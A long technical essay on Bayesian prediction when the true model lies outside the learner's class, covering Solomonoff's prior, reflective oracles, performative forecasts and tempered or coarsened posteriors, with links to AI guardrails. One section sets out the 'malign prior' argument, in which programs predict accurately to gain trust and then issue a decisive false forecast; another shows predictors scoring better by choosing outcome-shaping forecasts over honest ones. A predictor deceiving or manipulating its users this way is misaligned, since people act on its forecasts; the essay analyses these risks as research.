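Choose a programming language in which no complete program is the beginning of another, and measure programs in bits. Each program gives probabilities for the next symbol, given the symbols so far. Solomonoff's prior is:

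w(program) = 2^(−length in bits)

Each extra bit halves a program's weight, and the weights add up to at most 1. Updating then follows Bayes' rule as usual, so the ln(1/w) bound becomes:

expected total KL error over all time ≤ length of the shortest true program × ln 2

If the shortest true program has 1,000 bits, the total error is at most 693 nats, no matter how much data there is. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) gives a similar result for sequences without randomness. The number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the length of the shortest program that prints the sequence.

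A class of all computer programs seems to avoid misspecification. The alternating coin, the coin that lands heads 55% of the time and the runs that double in length each take a few lines of code, so a learner with this prior would soon predict all of them well. The class also contains every simulation of physics that a computer could run.

A program's length depends on the language it is written in, but only up to a constant. If an interpreter for one language can be written in another in 100,000 bits, switching to the second language adds at most 100,000 bits to any program and about 69,000 nats to the bound. The extra error doesn't grow with the data, but a learner with little data could still be making it when the data runs out.

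The forecasts of Solomonoff's predictor depend on the choice of programming language, and no computer can run it. Its defenders reply that different languages lead to the same forecasts as data accumulate, and that computable approximations exist. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) argues that these replies conflict, because the forecasts of computable approximations based on different languages don't always converge.

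### Why no computer can run it

The weight the predictor should give a program that has printed nothing for a million steps depends on whether the program will eventually print a 1 or never print anything. No algorithm can determine this for every program. Running more programs for longer brings the estimates closer to the ideal probabilities, but nobody can tell how close they are.

A cleverer algorithm wouldn't help, because every predictor that a computer can run is misspecified for some sequence that a computer can print. Given any such predictor, a second program can run it, read its forecast for the next bit and print the bit with the lower probability. The predictor then loses at least ln 2, or 0.69 nats, on every bit, yet the program that prints the sequence is only slightly longer than the predictor. If the predictor is a million bits long and the added code is 1,000 bits, Solomonoff's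 ideal would lose at most about 694,000 nats in total. The computable predictor loses that much by about the millionth bit and keeps losing at the same rate.

Nobody will come across this sequence by accident. But if people read a predictor's forecasts and react to them, the predictor becomes part of the process that generates its data, so a program for that process has to include a copy of the predictor.

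The ideal predictor can also face a world outside its class. AIXI, an idealized agent that Hutter proposed in 2000, predicts its environment with Solomonoff's prior and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment in its class, so a world that contains a second AIXI is outside the class.

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, examined a version of the universal predictor that also predicts its own actions. Suppose every second bit is an observation that copies the action before it. This rule is easy to spot in the record, but for some uncomputable sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes reliably confident of it, and its total log loss on the copied bits grows without limit.

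The problem arises partly because some programs stop printing, so the predictor's probabilities for the next bit can add up to less than 1. Wyeth and Hutter show that rescaling them to add up to 1 lets the predictor learn any computable environment without randomness. They doubt that this extends to environments with randomness, but the question is open. They chose the actions to make the predictor fail, and don't know whether the agent would ever act that way.

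### Predictors that predict each other

Game theorists found this problem in repeated games. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that players who know the game learn to predict each other if each gives positive prior weight to the other's actual strategy. Their play then approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. The condition on the priors, called a grain of truth, is hard to satisfy.

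*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Suppose each player considers only strategies that cooperate until some fixed round or until the other player defects, then defect forever. These include a strategy with no fixed round, which never defects first. Whatever weights a player gives these strategies, the best response is also in the class, so both players have a grain of truth. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

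Adding the missing best response to the other player's class doesn't solve the problem, because it changes that player's beliefs and so may change their best response, which may then be missing from the first player's class. We need a class that already contains the best responses of players who use it. Before 2016, researchers knew of such classes only for toy examples.

Leike and colleagues construct a large class with a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that programs can query. A program can query whether some program, run with access to the same oracle, outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number p. The oracle must return yes if the probability is greater than p and no if it is less. If the two are equal, it may return a random answer.

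The oracle's random answers prevent a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether the program itself will output 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then do the opposite. If the oracle always answers yes, the program always outputs 0, and if it always answers no, the program always outputs 1, so both answers are wrong. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and in that case the oracle is allowed to answer randomly.

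The class of all programs with access to such an oracle contains every computable environment. It also contains Bayesian agents that use the class itself, so one of these agents can have a true model of a world that includes other agents as powerful as it is.

The oracle isn't computable, but Leike and colleagues describe an algorithm whose estimates converge to the oracle's answers. The algorithm lists answers to more and more questions with increasing precision, and backtracks whenever it finds an inconsistency. We can stop it at any time and use its current estimates, but we can't know how good they are. Leike and colleagues call their solution "purely theoretical".

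The solution also restricts how the world can learn about forecasts. The contrarian program can learn about them only by asking the oracle, which answers at random in exactly the cases where a definite answer would let the program contradict the forecast. Someone who reads a published forecast of 50% doesn't have to ask the oracle, and can make the forecast wrong by always responding to it in the same way.

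Even with a grain of truth, good predictions don't ensure good decisions. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies, a game in which the first player wins if two pennies show the same side and the second wins if they differ. Suppose the first player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the second always plays heads. The second wins a third of the time but could win every time by repeating tails, tails, heads.

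If the players don't know the rules in advance, there are priors under which both continue like this forever. Under each player's prior, any change of strategy would very likely end all future rewards. Neither tries a change, so neither discovers the mistake. Each accurately predicts what happens, but not what would happen after a different move. Agents that occasionally draw one hypothesis from their posterior and act on it explore enough to avoid this trap.

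### A predictor that includes itself

In Leike and colleagues' class, an agent still treats its own choices as separate from the world. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) extends their construction to an agent with consistent beliefs about its own strategy. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) goes further and makes each hypothesis a program for a whole universe, which generates both the agent's observations and its actions.

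Meulemans and colleagues propose a different oracle, which answers questions about the forecasts of a single universal predictor. That predictor averages over programs that can use the same oracle, weighting them by length. They prove that a consistent predictor of this kind exists and that its forecasts converge to the truth in every universe in its class.

A reflective oracle arbitrarily assigns the missing probability of programs that never finish to 0 or 1. The new oracle has the advantage of leaving such programs out of the average, but it requires every agent to use the same prior and lets agents plan only a limited number of steps ahead.

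The length-based prior also favours universes in which an agent resembles its surroundings. If two agents run the same 1,000-bit program, a description of the universe has to include that program only once, while two unrelated programs of that length would take 2,000 bits. An agent with this prior therefore treats its own choices as evidence about what similar agents will do. It may cooperate with an exact copy of itself in the prisoner's dilemma because it expects the copy to make the same choice.

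These constructions show that realizability is mathematically consistent even for a predictor inside the world it predicts, but they don't give a real system a way to achieve it. Meulemans and colleagues point out that developers train today's models by gradient descent on separate batches of data, and that robustly training a network to approximate Bayesian prediction with such a prior remains an open problem.

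### When forecasts change the outcome

Log loss rewards accurate forecasts only if the forecast doesn't affect the outcome. Suppose that when a newspaper publishes a probability x that a bank will fail, the actual probability becomes 0.64 + 0.2x. A forecast of 80% is then correct, which makes it a fixed point, and its expected log loss is 0.500 nats. If the newspaper instead publishes 85.5%, the bank fails with probability 81.1%, and the expected loss is only 0.492 nats. The higher forecast is less accurate, but its loss is lower because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

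*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that this can happen under any strictly proper scoring rule. A rule, such as log loss, is strictly proper if only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts have no influence on outcomes. Under fairly mild assumptions about how the influence varies, the best-scoring forecast is almost never accurate unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero.

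Oesterheld and colleagues ran 948 simulations with five outcomes, a squared-error score and random influence of the forecast on the outcome. The average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. With only two outcomes and a limit on how strongly the forecast influences them, a special scoring rule can make the error as small as we like. But the penalty for a given error must then vary enormously across probabilities, so a predictor might be inaccurate where the penalty is tiny. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small in general.

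Some situations have no accurate forecast. Hudson (2025), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is over 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. A forecast of 90% leads to extra care, which lowers the risk to 20%, while a forecast of 20% leads to no extra care, so the risk stays at 90%. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, which gets the patient no extra care and leaves the risk at 90%.

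If the hospital instead randomly chose two in seven of the patients with a forecast of exactly 70% and treated them, the forecast would be right. The reflective oracle relies on the same kind of randomness, but nothing makes a real hospital behave this way.

Oesterheld and colleagues recommend holding the outcomes fixed while adjusting the forecast, as ordinary training on recorded data does. Suppose the newspaper repeatedly publishes a forecast, records how often banks fail and retrains. If it starts at 50%, its next forecasts for the bank above are 74%, 78.8% and 79.8%, approaching the accurate 80%. The hospital's forecasts would go back and forth across the threshold.

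When several forecasts would each come true if published, as in the earlier example of a bank run, the result of retraining depends on the starting forecast. If the fixed points are 10%, 60% and 90%, for example, retraining moves a forecast of 59% down towards 10% and one of 61% up towards 90%.

Scientist AI forbids developers from selecting predictors by their results after release, but a model could still learn to search for the forecast with the best expected score. Hudson's remedy is to ask at least two predictors what would happen after each possible action and score them against each other. If one predictor makes the outcome easier to predict, its rivals benefit equally, so it gains nothing. The main theorems assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities.

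All of these failures can occur even if a predictor has an exact model of how people will respond to its forecasts, so a true model in the class doesn't guarantee that the predictor's published forecasts will be accurate.

### Reasoners inside short programs

Suppose people run Solomonoff's predictor on a long record and base an important decision on its forecast. *Some problems with making induction benign, and approaches to them* gives an example in which a person will spend a year thinking in a sealed room, and the predictor must forecast that person's conclusions.

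In 2016, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that beings inside some of the programs could manipulate such forecasts. Mark Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (2020) lays out the argument in detail:

1. The prior penalizes long programs but not slow ones. A program that simulates a whole universe from simple starting conditions may be shorter than one that simulates a single room, because the contents of the room take many bits to list.
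2. Some short programs simulate universes in which intelligent beings evolve. Xu's example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that turn on and off according to simple rules. Xu guesses that the rules, a suitable starting pattern and a way of reading off the output take about 16 bytes, and gives 10 to 1,000 bytes as a reasonable range.
3. Some of these beings discover that their physics is simple. They infer that by controlling the cells the program reads out, they can affect forecasts in other universes where someone uses this prior.
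4. They simulate those universes, look for records that people will use to make important decisions, and output correct predictions of them. Their program therefore keeps its posterior weight while less accurate programs lose theirs.
5. At the decisive moment, they output a false prediction that leads people to do what they want.

For this to work, the program needs substantial weight compared with honest ones. An honest program must specify our physics and which bits in our universe make up the record. The beings can work out the second part themselves, so their program doesn't have to contain it. They can also ignore universes and decisions that don't matter to them. Xu guesses that they gain a factor of a million to a billion by concentrating on universes whose programming language favours them, and another factor of a thousand by concentrating on important decisions. Together, these factors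 amount to about 30 to 40 bits.

Xu uses a joke programming language to explain why the shortest program might take such a detour. The language is Python, except that programmers must type every letter ten times unless it is inside quotation marks. The shortest version of almost any long program is then ordinary Python in quotation marks, plus a command to run it. If ordinary Python has security flaws that the joke language lacks, nearly every short program has those flaws too.

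One objection is that a program which predicts correctly and then lies must be longer than one that only predicts correctly. Xu replies that the program specifies a simple universe and the beings in it decide to lie, so the lie isn't written into the program.

Another objection is that the simplest ways of reading output from a universe would sample cells that nobody can control, such as those at the beginning. Christiano answers, as Xu reports, that honest programs also need a complicated way to find the right bits, so only the difference in length matters.

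The beings would also have to use a lot of computing power to simulate other universes. Xu thinks this might still be worthwhile, since the amount of computation needed is fairly fixed and there are many universes to influence. Their efforts might also cancel out if different groups of beings want different things. Xu replies that one especially simple universe could dominate, or that each of 100 groups could act with a 1% chance and otherwise not interfere.

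These replies show that the objections aren't decisive, but they don't show that the strategic program is shorter than the honest one. Nobody has written either program, so the byte counts are guesses, and an error of only 5 bytes (40 bits) changes the odds by a factor of about a trillion.

Cole Wyeth, who wrote about AIXI with Hutter, takes the argument more seriously than before in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* (2025). Anything that makes predictions about our universe is part of that universe, but Solomonoff's prior doesn't favour worlds in which a computer is running the predictor. Wyeth thinks the beings might be able to exploit this mistake, but still has many reservations. A commenter on Wyeth's post expects the argument to fail once someone tries to formalize it, and adds that any real robot would use an approximation, to which the argument may not apply.

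### How the argument depends on the limit

Suppose the class contains the true program, which is 1,000 bits long, and a strategic program that is 960 bits long. As long as both predict the record perfectly, the odds stay at 2^40 (about a trillion) to one in favour of the strategic program.

Now suppose the strategic program assigns 99% probability to a false answer. The predictor loses about 4.6 nats, and the odds in favour of the strategic program fall by a factor of 100. After six such errors, the odds are about even and the predictor has lost 27 nats in total, far below the limit of 693. The bound therefore prevents the program from misleading people indefinitely, but it doesn't limit the damage each error can do. The first false answer could persuade people to build something catastrophic before the program loses its influence.

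If the truth is outside the class, the strategic program has to compete only with other imperfect models. Suppose it predicts ordinary text better than every honest model by 0.01 nats per token. After a million tokens, it has gained 10,000 nats on them, enough to offset more than 2,000 errors of 4.6 nats each. It can then rebuild its advantage by predicting well again. When the true program is in the class, no other program can expect to gain on it, so every lie uses up an advantage that the strategic program can't expect to rebuild.

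In the scenario the argument describes, the true model may be outside the class of all computer programs. If people act on the exact predictor's forecasts and the consequences enter the record, an uncomputable predictor helps produce the data. A class with one of the oracles could contain such a world and would restore the bound, but even then the first false answer could be the one that matters.

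The same limits on real learners may also rule out the strategic program. A learner that ran every 16-byte program would have to run about 3 × 10^38 of them, each for long enough for a civilization to evolve. A neural network does a fixed amount of computation per token, so it can't simulate the history of a universe before predicting the next word. So Christiano's argument, taken literally, is a poor guide to language models.

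The hidden planner that Cohen and Hutter discuss wouldn't need a simulated universe, but the fact that the Game of Life can be written as a short program is no evidence that gradient descent would produce such a planner.

Misspecification can therefore make this pessimistic argument stronger or weaker. If a learner's class contains a strategic program but not the truth, the learner is worse off than Solomonoff's ideal predictor, because nothing limits how often the program can mislead it. A learner too limited to contain such a program avoids this danger, although its forecasts may be much worse.

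## Changing how fast the posterior learns

As data accumulated, the two-coin learner became certain that the chance of heads was 75%, although the coin landed heads 55% of the time. One response is to give the data less weight, usually by raising the likelihood to a power below 1. More recent proposals limit the total weight the data can ever have, or score the models' average forecast instead of scoring each model separately.

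### A power on the likelihood

The likelihood of a model is the probability that it gave to the data. A generalized posterior raises the likelihood to a power η, called the learning rate, which is unrelated to the step size in network training:

posterior weight ∝ prior weight · (likelihood)^η

Setting η = 1 gives ordinary Bayes, while the posterior stays equal to the prior at η = 0. As η grows very large, the posterior concentrates on whichever model fits the data best.

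With η = 0.4, each head multiplies the odds for the 0.75 coin by 1.55 instead of 3. After 550 heads and 450 tails, the odds are about 10^19 to 1 instead of 5 × 10^47 to 1. The forecast is still almost exactly 0.75, so raising the likelihood to a constant power delays the certainty but doesn't prevent it.

A constant power η exactly corrects some mistakes. When someone wrote down every toss four times, the learner counted four times as much evidence as there was, and η = 1/4 corrects this. But when one parameter had to describe two different coins, the problem was where the posterior settled, which no value of η changes.

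Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, go beyond likelihoods. Suppose we want to know the median income in a city but have no believable model of how incomes vary. The median is the number θ with the smallest expected value of |θ − x|, where x is a random person's income. So we can put a prior on θ and update it with that loss:

posterior weight ∝ prior weight · e^(−w · total loss)

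They argue for this form from coherence, the requirement that updating on one observation and then another give the same result as updating on both together. With log loss and w = 1, the formula is Bayes' rule.

The weight w has the same role as η. Log loss has a natural scale, but the scale of the loss for the median depends on the units, so switching from thousands of dollars to dollars makes it 1,000 times larger. Someone therefore has to choose w. *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?* (2026) treats the learning rate in such updates as part of specifying the decision problem, because the rules of probability don't determine it. Bissiri and colleagues leave the weight at 1 for log loss even when the model is wrong, but other statisticians have found reasons to change it.

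### Easy data that ruin a regression

The best-known reason comes from *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014). In its simplest example, the task is to predict a number y from a number x. Each model is a polynomial curve of degree up to 50 plus normally distributed noise with the same variance at every x. The prior favours simple curves.

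Each data point starts with a fair coin toss. On heads, x is a random number between −1 and 1, and y is noise around zero. On tails, x and y are both exactly zero. The correct curve is therefore the flat line y = 0, which the class contains. The class is wrong only about the noise, which is substantial for half the points and absent for the rest. The KL-closest model is the flat line with a noise variance halfway between zero and the variance of the heads points.

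After 100 points, ordinary Bayes predicts a curve that is far from zero at most values of x. It does well when given only the 50 or so points that aren't at (0,0), so the points that make it fail lie exactly on the correct curve. A generalized posterior with η near 0.4 does well on all 100 points.

In Grünwald and van Ommen's main experiments, the models could use up to 50 inputs, only four of which mattered. Over roughly the first 100 points, the average squared error of ordinary Bayes was about three times that of the best model. Ordinary Bayes recovered with enough data, but took much longer with 100 inputs than with 50. They infer, but did not prove, that it would never recover with infinitely many inputs. With a smaller η, the learner needed about twice as much data as when the model was correct, which is about as good as anyone could expect when half the points carry almost no information.

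They describe their setup as "evilly chosen", and nobody knows how often real data behave like this. But the result persisted across many variations, and other standard methods, including cross-validation with log loss, failed too.

### How an average can beat all its members

Ordinary Bayes guarantees a total log loss close to that of the best model in the class, and this guarantee held in the experiment. In fact, the Bayesian's log loss was lower than the best model's for about the first 100 points, and this caused the trouble.

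For a fair coin, an equal mixture of the 0.25 and 0.75 coins has an expected loss of 0.693 nats per toss, compared with 0.837 for either coin alone. The two-coin posterior soon moved away from equal weights, but in a large class the posterior can maintain a mixture that predicts well for a long time.

In the regression, a curve that bends to follow the noisy points can have a small noise variance. This lowers its log loss at x = 0, where all such curves pass close to the data. Elsewhere the curves disagree, so their average forecast is wide there and narrow at x = 0, like the true distribution and unlike any single model in the class. The average forecast's log loss improves more at x = 0 than it worsens elsewhere, so the posterior stays spread over complicated curves that are each poor. The squared error is so high because the centre of the forecast is in the wrong place away from zero.

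Grünwald and van Ommen call this hypercompression, because a lower log loss means that the forecasts could compress the data into fewer bits. If the prior were right, so that nature drew a model from it and generated the data from that model, the Bayesian's forecasts would beat the model by K nats or more with probability at most e^(−K). In the experiment, the Bayesian led the best model by more than 30 nats after about 90 data points, which would have a probability below one in ten trillion if the prior were right.

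They conclude that anyone who cares only about log loss should keep η at 1. This would apply to pretraining a language model. Lowering η makes log loss somewhat worse but produces models that are individually good, which is worthwhile only if someone wants to use those models for something other than minimizing log loss.

### Choosing the learning rate

The obvious way to choose η is to try several values and keep the one with the lowest log loss. In this experiment, that picks a value close to 1 and repairs nothing, because it rewards the misleading average. Grünwald and van Ommen's algorithm, SafeBayes, changes the score:

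1. List candidate values of η. They used 25, from 1 down to 1/256.
2. For each value, go through the data in order and compute the generalized posterior from the points so far.
3. Work out the log loss of every model on the next point, and average these losses using the posterior weights.
4. Add up these averages over the whole dataset, and choose the η with the lowest total.

Step 3 averages the models' losses instead of taking the loss of their average forecast. If two equally weighted models give heads probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75 and the coin lands heads, their losses are 1.386 and 0.288 nats, which average 0.837. The loss of their average forecast is 0.693. Models can't improve the SafeBayes score by compensating for each other's errors, so the score is good only when most of the weight is on models that predict well individually. In the regression, SafeBayes usually chose a learning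 rate near 0.4.

Grünwald had already proved that this procedure finds the KL-closest model if the data are independent, the prior gives enough weight to models near the closest one, and no two models' probabilities for an outcome differ by more than some fixed factor. Strictly, the result is about the average of the posteriors at all sample sizes so far. The regression models violate the fixed-factor condition, so the evidence for them is experimental.

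The difference between the two scores, 0.144 nats in the coin example, is called the mixability gap. It can serve as a warning sign because anyone can compute it without knowing the true distribution. Under some conditions, a Bayesian who believes the prior should expect the total gap to grow roughly like a power of the logarithm of the sample size. But for the fair coin it should grow much faster, like the square root of the number of tosses, because the posterior keeps returning to even odds. The posterior looks confident at almost every toss, which hides the problem, but the total gap reveals it.

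But the alarm doesn't go off for the coin with a heads probability of 0.55, because the learner soon becomes certain of the 0.75 coin and the gap falls to zero. SafeBayes doesn't help this learner either. Its score favours the η that gets the learner to the 0.75 coin fastest, which on average is η = 1. This is a success by SafeBayes's own standard, because the 0.75 coin is the best model in the class.

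SafeBayes is one of several ways to choose η. *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference* (Wu and Martin, 2020) tested four, including SafeBayes, by checking how often 95% credible intervals, or regions for several parameters at once, contained the right answer. Two others set η by matching a theoretical target, either the information that Bayes would expect to gain if the model were correct or the spread of estimates from randomly reweighted data. The fourth, from earlier work by Syring and Martin, draws many artificial datasets from the real one and adjusts η until the intervals have the right coverage on them.

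In their hardest linear regression, the noise was up to 100 times larger for some observations than for others, while the model assumed that it was constant. These are averages over 1,000 datasets:

| Method | η with 100 observations | Coverage | η with 400 observations | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adjust until coverage is right | 0.54 | 98% | 0.53 | 95% |
| SafeBayes | 0.75 | 87% | 0.78 | 84% |
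| Match expected information gain | 0.94 | 80% | 0.89 | 81% |
| Match reweighted data | 2.45 | 38% | 1.25 | 69% |

Adjusting for coverage works best, which isn't surprising, since coverage is what the comparison measures. It has no general proof behind it.

All four methods failed on a medical example, where the aim was to estimate how much a test result must improve before patients are more likely than not to say that a treatment worked. Wu and Martin fitted a standard curve to the patients' answers, but the true curve had a different shape. In the most severe case, coverage fell from between 73% and 75% with 100 patients to between 23% and 29% with 400. The posterior was centred in the wrong place, and η only changes its width, so more data made the intervals narrower around the wrong value.

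Changing the loss worked. Following the approach of Bissiri and colleagues, Wu and Martin put a prior directly on the threshold, rather than modelling the whole curve, and counted how many patients each threshold misclassified. With η adjusted for coverage, the intervals contained the right answer about 96% of the time at every sample size, although with 400 patients they were nearly three times as long. SafeBayes, applied to the same loss, gave values of η close to 1, and its coverage with 400 patients was only 62%.

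### A cap on how much the data count

Evidence keeps building up under any fixed η. In *Robust Bayesian inference via coarsening*, Miller and Dunson (2015) use a power that shrinks as data accumulate. They assume that the recorded data are a slightly corrupted version of ideal data that do follow some model in the class. They therefore score each model by how likely it was to produce data close to the recorded data, as measured by KL divergence, whereas ordinary Bayes uses the probability of producing exactly the recorded data.

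The analyst rarely knows how large the corruption is, so they give its size an exponential prior with mean 1/m. The result is then approximately a generalized posterior with:

η = 1 / (1 + n/m)

Here n is the number of observations. When n is much smaller than m, this is nearly ordinary Bayes. As n grows, n·η approaches m, so the data never count for more than m observations.

Their simplest example tests whether a coin is fair. The analyst gives a probability of 1/2 to a fair coin and spreads the rest evenly over all other biases. Recording errors might shift the share of heads by about 0.02, which leads to m = 1,250. Suppose the coin is fair but errors raise the recorded share of heads to 0.51. After 100,000 tosses, ordinary Bayes gives a fair coin a probability of about one in two million, while the coarsened posterior gives it 96%. If the recorded share is 0.56, which errors of the expected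 size can't explain, the coarsened posterior gives a fair coin 0.4%.

A coarsened posterior can also protect conclusions about structure, such as the number of groups in the data. Miller and Dunson generated data from two groups with slightly lopsided distributions and analysed them with a model that assumes symmetrical ones. As the data grew, ordinary Bayes kept adding groups to fit the lopsidedness, while the coarsened posterior settled on two.

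With this approach, the posterior stays vaguer than it needs to be if the model is better than the analyst expected. The power also depends on the total number of observations, so the analyst can't simply use the coarsened posterior from earlier data as the prior for new data. The approximation therefore loses the coherence that Bissiri and colleagues started from.

### Scoring the average forecast

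A coarsened posterior remains uncertain because someone decided in advance how uncertain it should be. McLatchie, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues (2025), in *Predictively Oriented Posteriors*, let the data decide. Ordinary and generalized Bayes both choose the weights Q over the models that minimize:

(λ/n) · (total log loss of the models, averaged over Q) + KL divergence of Q from the prior

With λ = n this gives ordinary Bayes, and in general η is λ/n. Since the first term averages the losses of the models, it is smallest when all the weight is on the single best one. A predictively oriented posterior minimizes this instead:

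(λ/n) · (total log loss of the *average forecast* under Q) + KL divergence of Q from the prior

If a mixture predicts better than any single model, the weights stay spread out no matter how much data arrives. SafeBayes does the opposite, penalizing models that predict well only as a group.

Suppose a fair coin lands heads 516 times in 1,000 tosses, which is a typical result. For a learner that considers only coins with heads probabilities of 0.25 and 0.75, ordinary Bayes gives odds of about 2 × 10^15 to 1 in favour of the 0.75 coin. With η = 0.4 the odds are still over a million to one, so both posteriors forecast heads with probability 0.75. With λ = √n, which is the rate in the paper's main theorem if logarithms are ignored, the predictively oriented posterior gives the 0.75 coin a weight of 53% and forecasts 0.514.

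The table shows each learner's forecast for heads in the long run:

| Posterior | Fair coin, equal priors | Fair coin, prior of 9 to 1 for the 0.75 coin | Coin with 0.55 heads, equal priors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Bayes | swings between 0.25 and 0.75 | swings between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75 |
| η = 0.4 | swings more slowly | swings more slowly | 0.75 |
| Coarsened, m = 10 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.625 |
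| Predictively oriented | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |

Coarsening stops the swings because the lead of heads over tails becomes small relative to the number of tosses. But the learner then returns to its prior, so it predicts the fair coin correctly only if the prior is even. The predictively oriented posterior finds the right mixture in every column. SafeBayes can't help with the fair coin because both models have the same expected loss, so every η gets the same expected score.

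McLatchie and colleagues prove that this holds more generally for independent data, under regularity conditions. If some average of the models equals the truth, the forecasts converge to the truth. If no average equals the truth but some average beats every single model, the forecasts converge to the best average and have lower expected error than those of ordinary or generalized Bayes. If the class contains the truth, the new method loses little.

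The improvement comes only from averaging models in the class. If the coin lands heads 90% of the time, the best average puts all its weight on the 0.75 coin, and the learner becomes as certain of the wrong answer as an ordinary Bayesian. On the alternating coin, the best average is 1/2, which misses the pattern. The theorems don't cover dependent data such as text, though the method also did better than generalized Bayes on river flows and on house prices in neighbouring districts.

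McLatchie and colleagues applied the method to 5,988 putts by professional golfers, using a model in which the chance of success depends on distance. The posterior had two peaks, which they suggest may reflect two groups of golfers, one better at long putts. That is possible, but the data record only distances and outcomes, and a single group with a differently shaped curve would predict the same results. The peaks therefore show only that the original curve doesn't fit.

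Computation is the main obstacle. The method has no simple updating formula, and McLatchie and colleagues approximate the posterior with a set of interacting samples. They say naive versions are infeasible for high-dimensional problems, which include large language models.

### Why neural networks seemed to need the opposite

In 2020, Wenzel and colleagues reported that Bayesian neural networks predicted better with η well above 1. To classify images or film reviews, they sampled many networks from an approximate posterior and averaged the forecasts. At η = 1, the average did worse than a single network trained in the standard way, but it improved as they raised η to sharpen the posterior. They raised both the likelihood and the prior to the power η, so this wasn't exactly the generalized posterior defined above. Researchers call this the cold posterior effect because η is the inverse of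 a temperature, so a higher η means a lower temperature.

Later work traced much of the effect to how people prepare the data. Laurence Aitchison pointed out that the makers of image datasets often keep only images whose label several people agree on. If a model gives a label probability p, the chance that four independent labellers all choose it is p^4. The correct likelihood for such a label is therefore the usual one raised to the fourth power, and η = 4 is ordinary Bayes with the right model. In 2021, Izmailov and colleagues sampled from the posterior much more accurately and found that the effect largely disappeared without data augmentation, which means training on randomly cropped or flipped copies of images. With augmentation, the loss no longer corresponds to a proper likelihood.

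So these findings don't contradict the regression result. Copied data need an η below 1 because they overstate the evidence, while curated labels need an η above 1 because they understate it. The alternating coin also needs an η above 1, because its intervals were too wide.

An η that improves forecasts may still be bad for other purposes. In Wu and Martin's comparison, one method chose an average η of 2.45. It estimated the coefficients about as accurately as the other methods, but its 95% regions contained the true values only 38% of the time. If a guardrail depends on calibrated uncertainty, its learning rate shouldn't be chosen from experiments that measure only accuracy.

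### What a guardrail would gain

In the earlier example, the guardrail dropped a justified warning after about 370 observations, because a theory that put the risk at 1% predicted the recorded data slightly better than one that put it at 40%. With η = 0.4, it would have dropped it after about 920. SafeBayes would not justify even that delay, because it also favours the better predictor.

Coarsening could keep the warning permanently. If m is below about 370, the odds against the more worrying theory never reach 40 to 1. However, the designers would need to know roughly how much worse the theory with the right warning predicts everything else. The cap would also protect bad warnings, because a theory that gives every action a 90% risk and predicts the data just as poorly would stay in contention forever, and the guardrail would block every action.

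A predictively oriented posterior keeps the worrying theory only if it improves the average forecast of recorded outcomes. Otherwise the theory's weight still goes to zero, though more slowly. If the theory stays, its weight measures how useful it is in a mixture. For the fair coin, a weight of 1/2 on each model isn't a belief that one of them is right. The guardrail of Bengio and colleagues multiplies each theory's posterior probability by its harm estimate, and with these weights the product would no longer have its intended meaning.

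Averaging gives a limited improvement in rare contexts. In the earlier example, model B was perfect in a rare context, but ordinary Bayes soon gave it almost no weight because model A was slightly better in common ones. An average that gives B a weight of 18% has a lower overall loss than A alone, so a method that scores the average would keep some weight on B. In the rare context, this average reduces the error from A's 2.0 nats to 1.23, which still gives the correct token a probability of only 29%. If the context were ten times rarer, A's overall loss would be so much lower that the best average might give B no weight.

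The medical example suggests a more direct approach, which is to choose a loss that targets harm and tune η for it. This could work well for harms that happen often enough to appear in the records, such as minor software failures. But a harm that has never happened contributes nothing to any loss, whatever the value of η. If the data provide no indirect evidence about such a harm either, its estimated probability stays at its prior value, so any caution about it has to be built into the prior.

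## Using sets of distributions as hypotheses

Every hypothesis so far has been a single complete distribution, which assigns a probability to everything the learner might observe. A theory that is right about a danger can therefore lose its weight by predicting unrelated data slightly worse than a rival. In the theory of imprecise probability, a hypothesis can be a set of distributions, which fixes some probabilities and leaves others open.

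*Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) describes the usual version, in which the belief is a credal set (a closed set that contains every average of its members) and the agent picks the action with the best worst case. If we know only that the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn is between 30% and 45%, a ticket that pays $100 for red is worth $30 in the worst case, and a ticket that pays $100 for any other colour is worth $55. With a single probability, the two values would add up to $100.

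Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who posts as Diffractor, extended this to learning agents in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (2020). An infra-Bayesian agent has a prior over sets, with weight w_i on set M_i, and chooses the plan with the highest value of:

Σ w_i · (lowest expected reward under any distribution in M_i)

If every set has one member, using sets as hypotheses is ordinary Bayesian decision-making. Otherwise, realizability requires only that the true distribution belong to one of the sets.

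### Securing the even bits

Kosoy's standard example is a sequence in which every even-numbered bit is 0 and the odd-numbered bits follow no rule that the learner can represent. Suppose that about 90% of the odd bits happen to be 1s, and that an ordinary Bayesian starts with equal weights on two models:

| | Chance of 0 on even bits | Chance of 1 on odd bits | Average loss per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
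| Model A | 100% | 50% | 0.693 nats |
| Model B | 80% | 90% | 0.548 nats |

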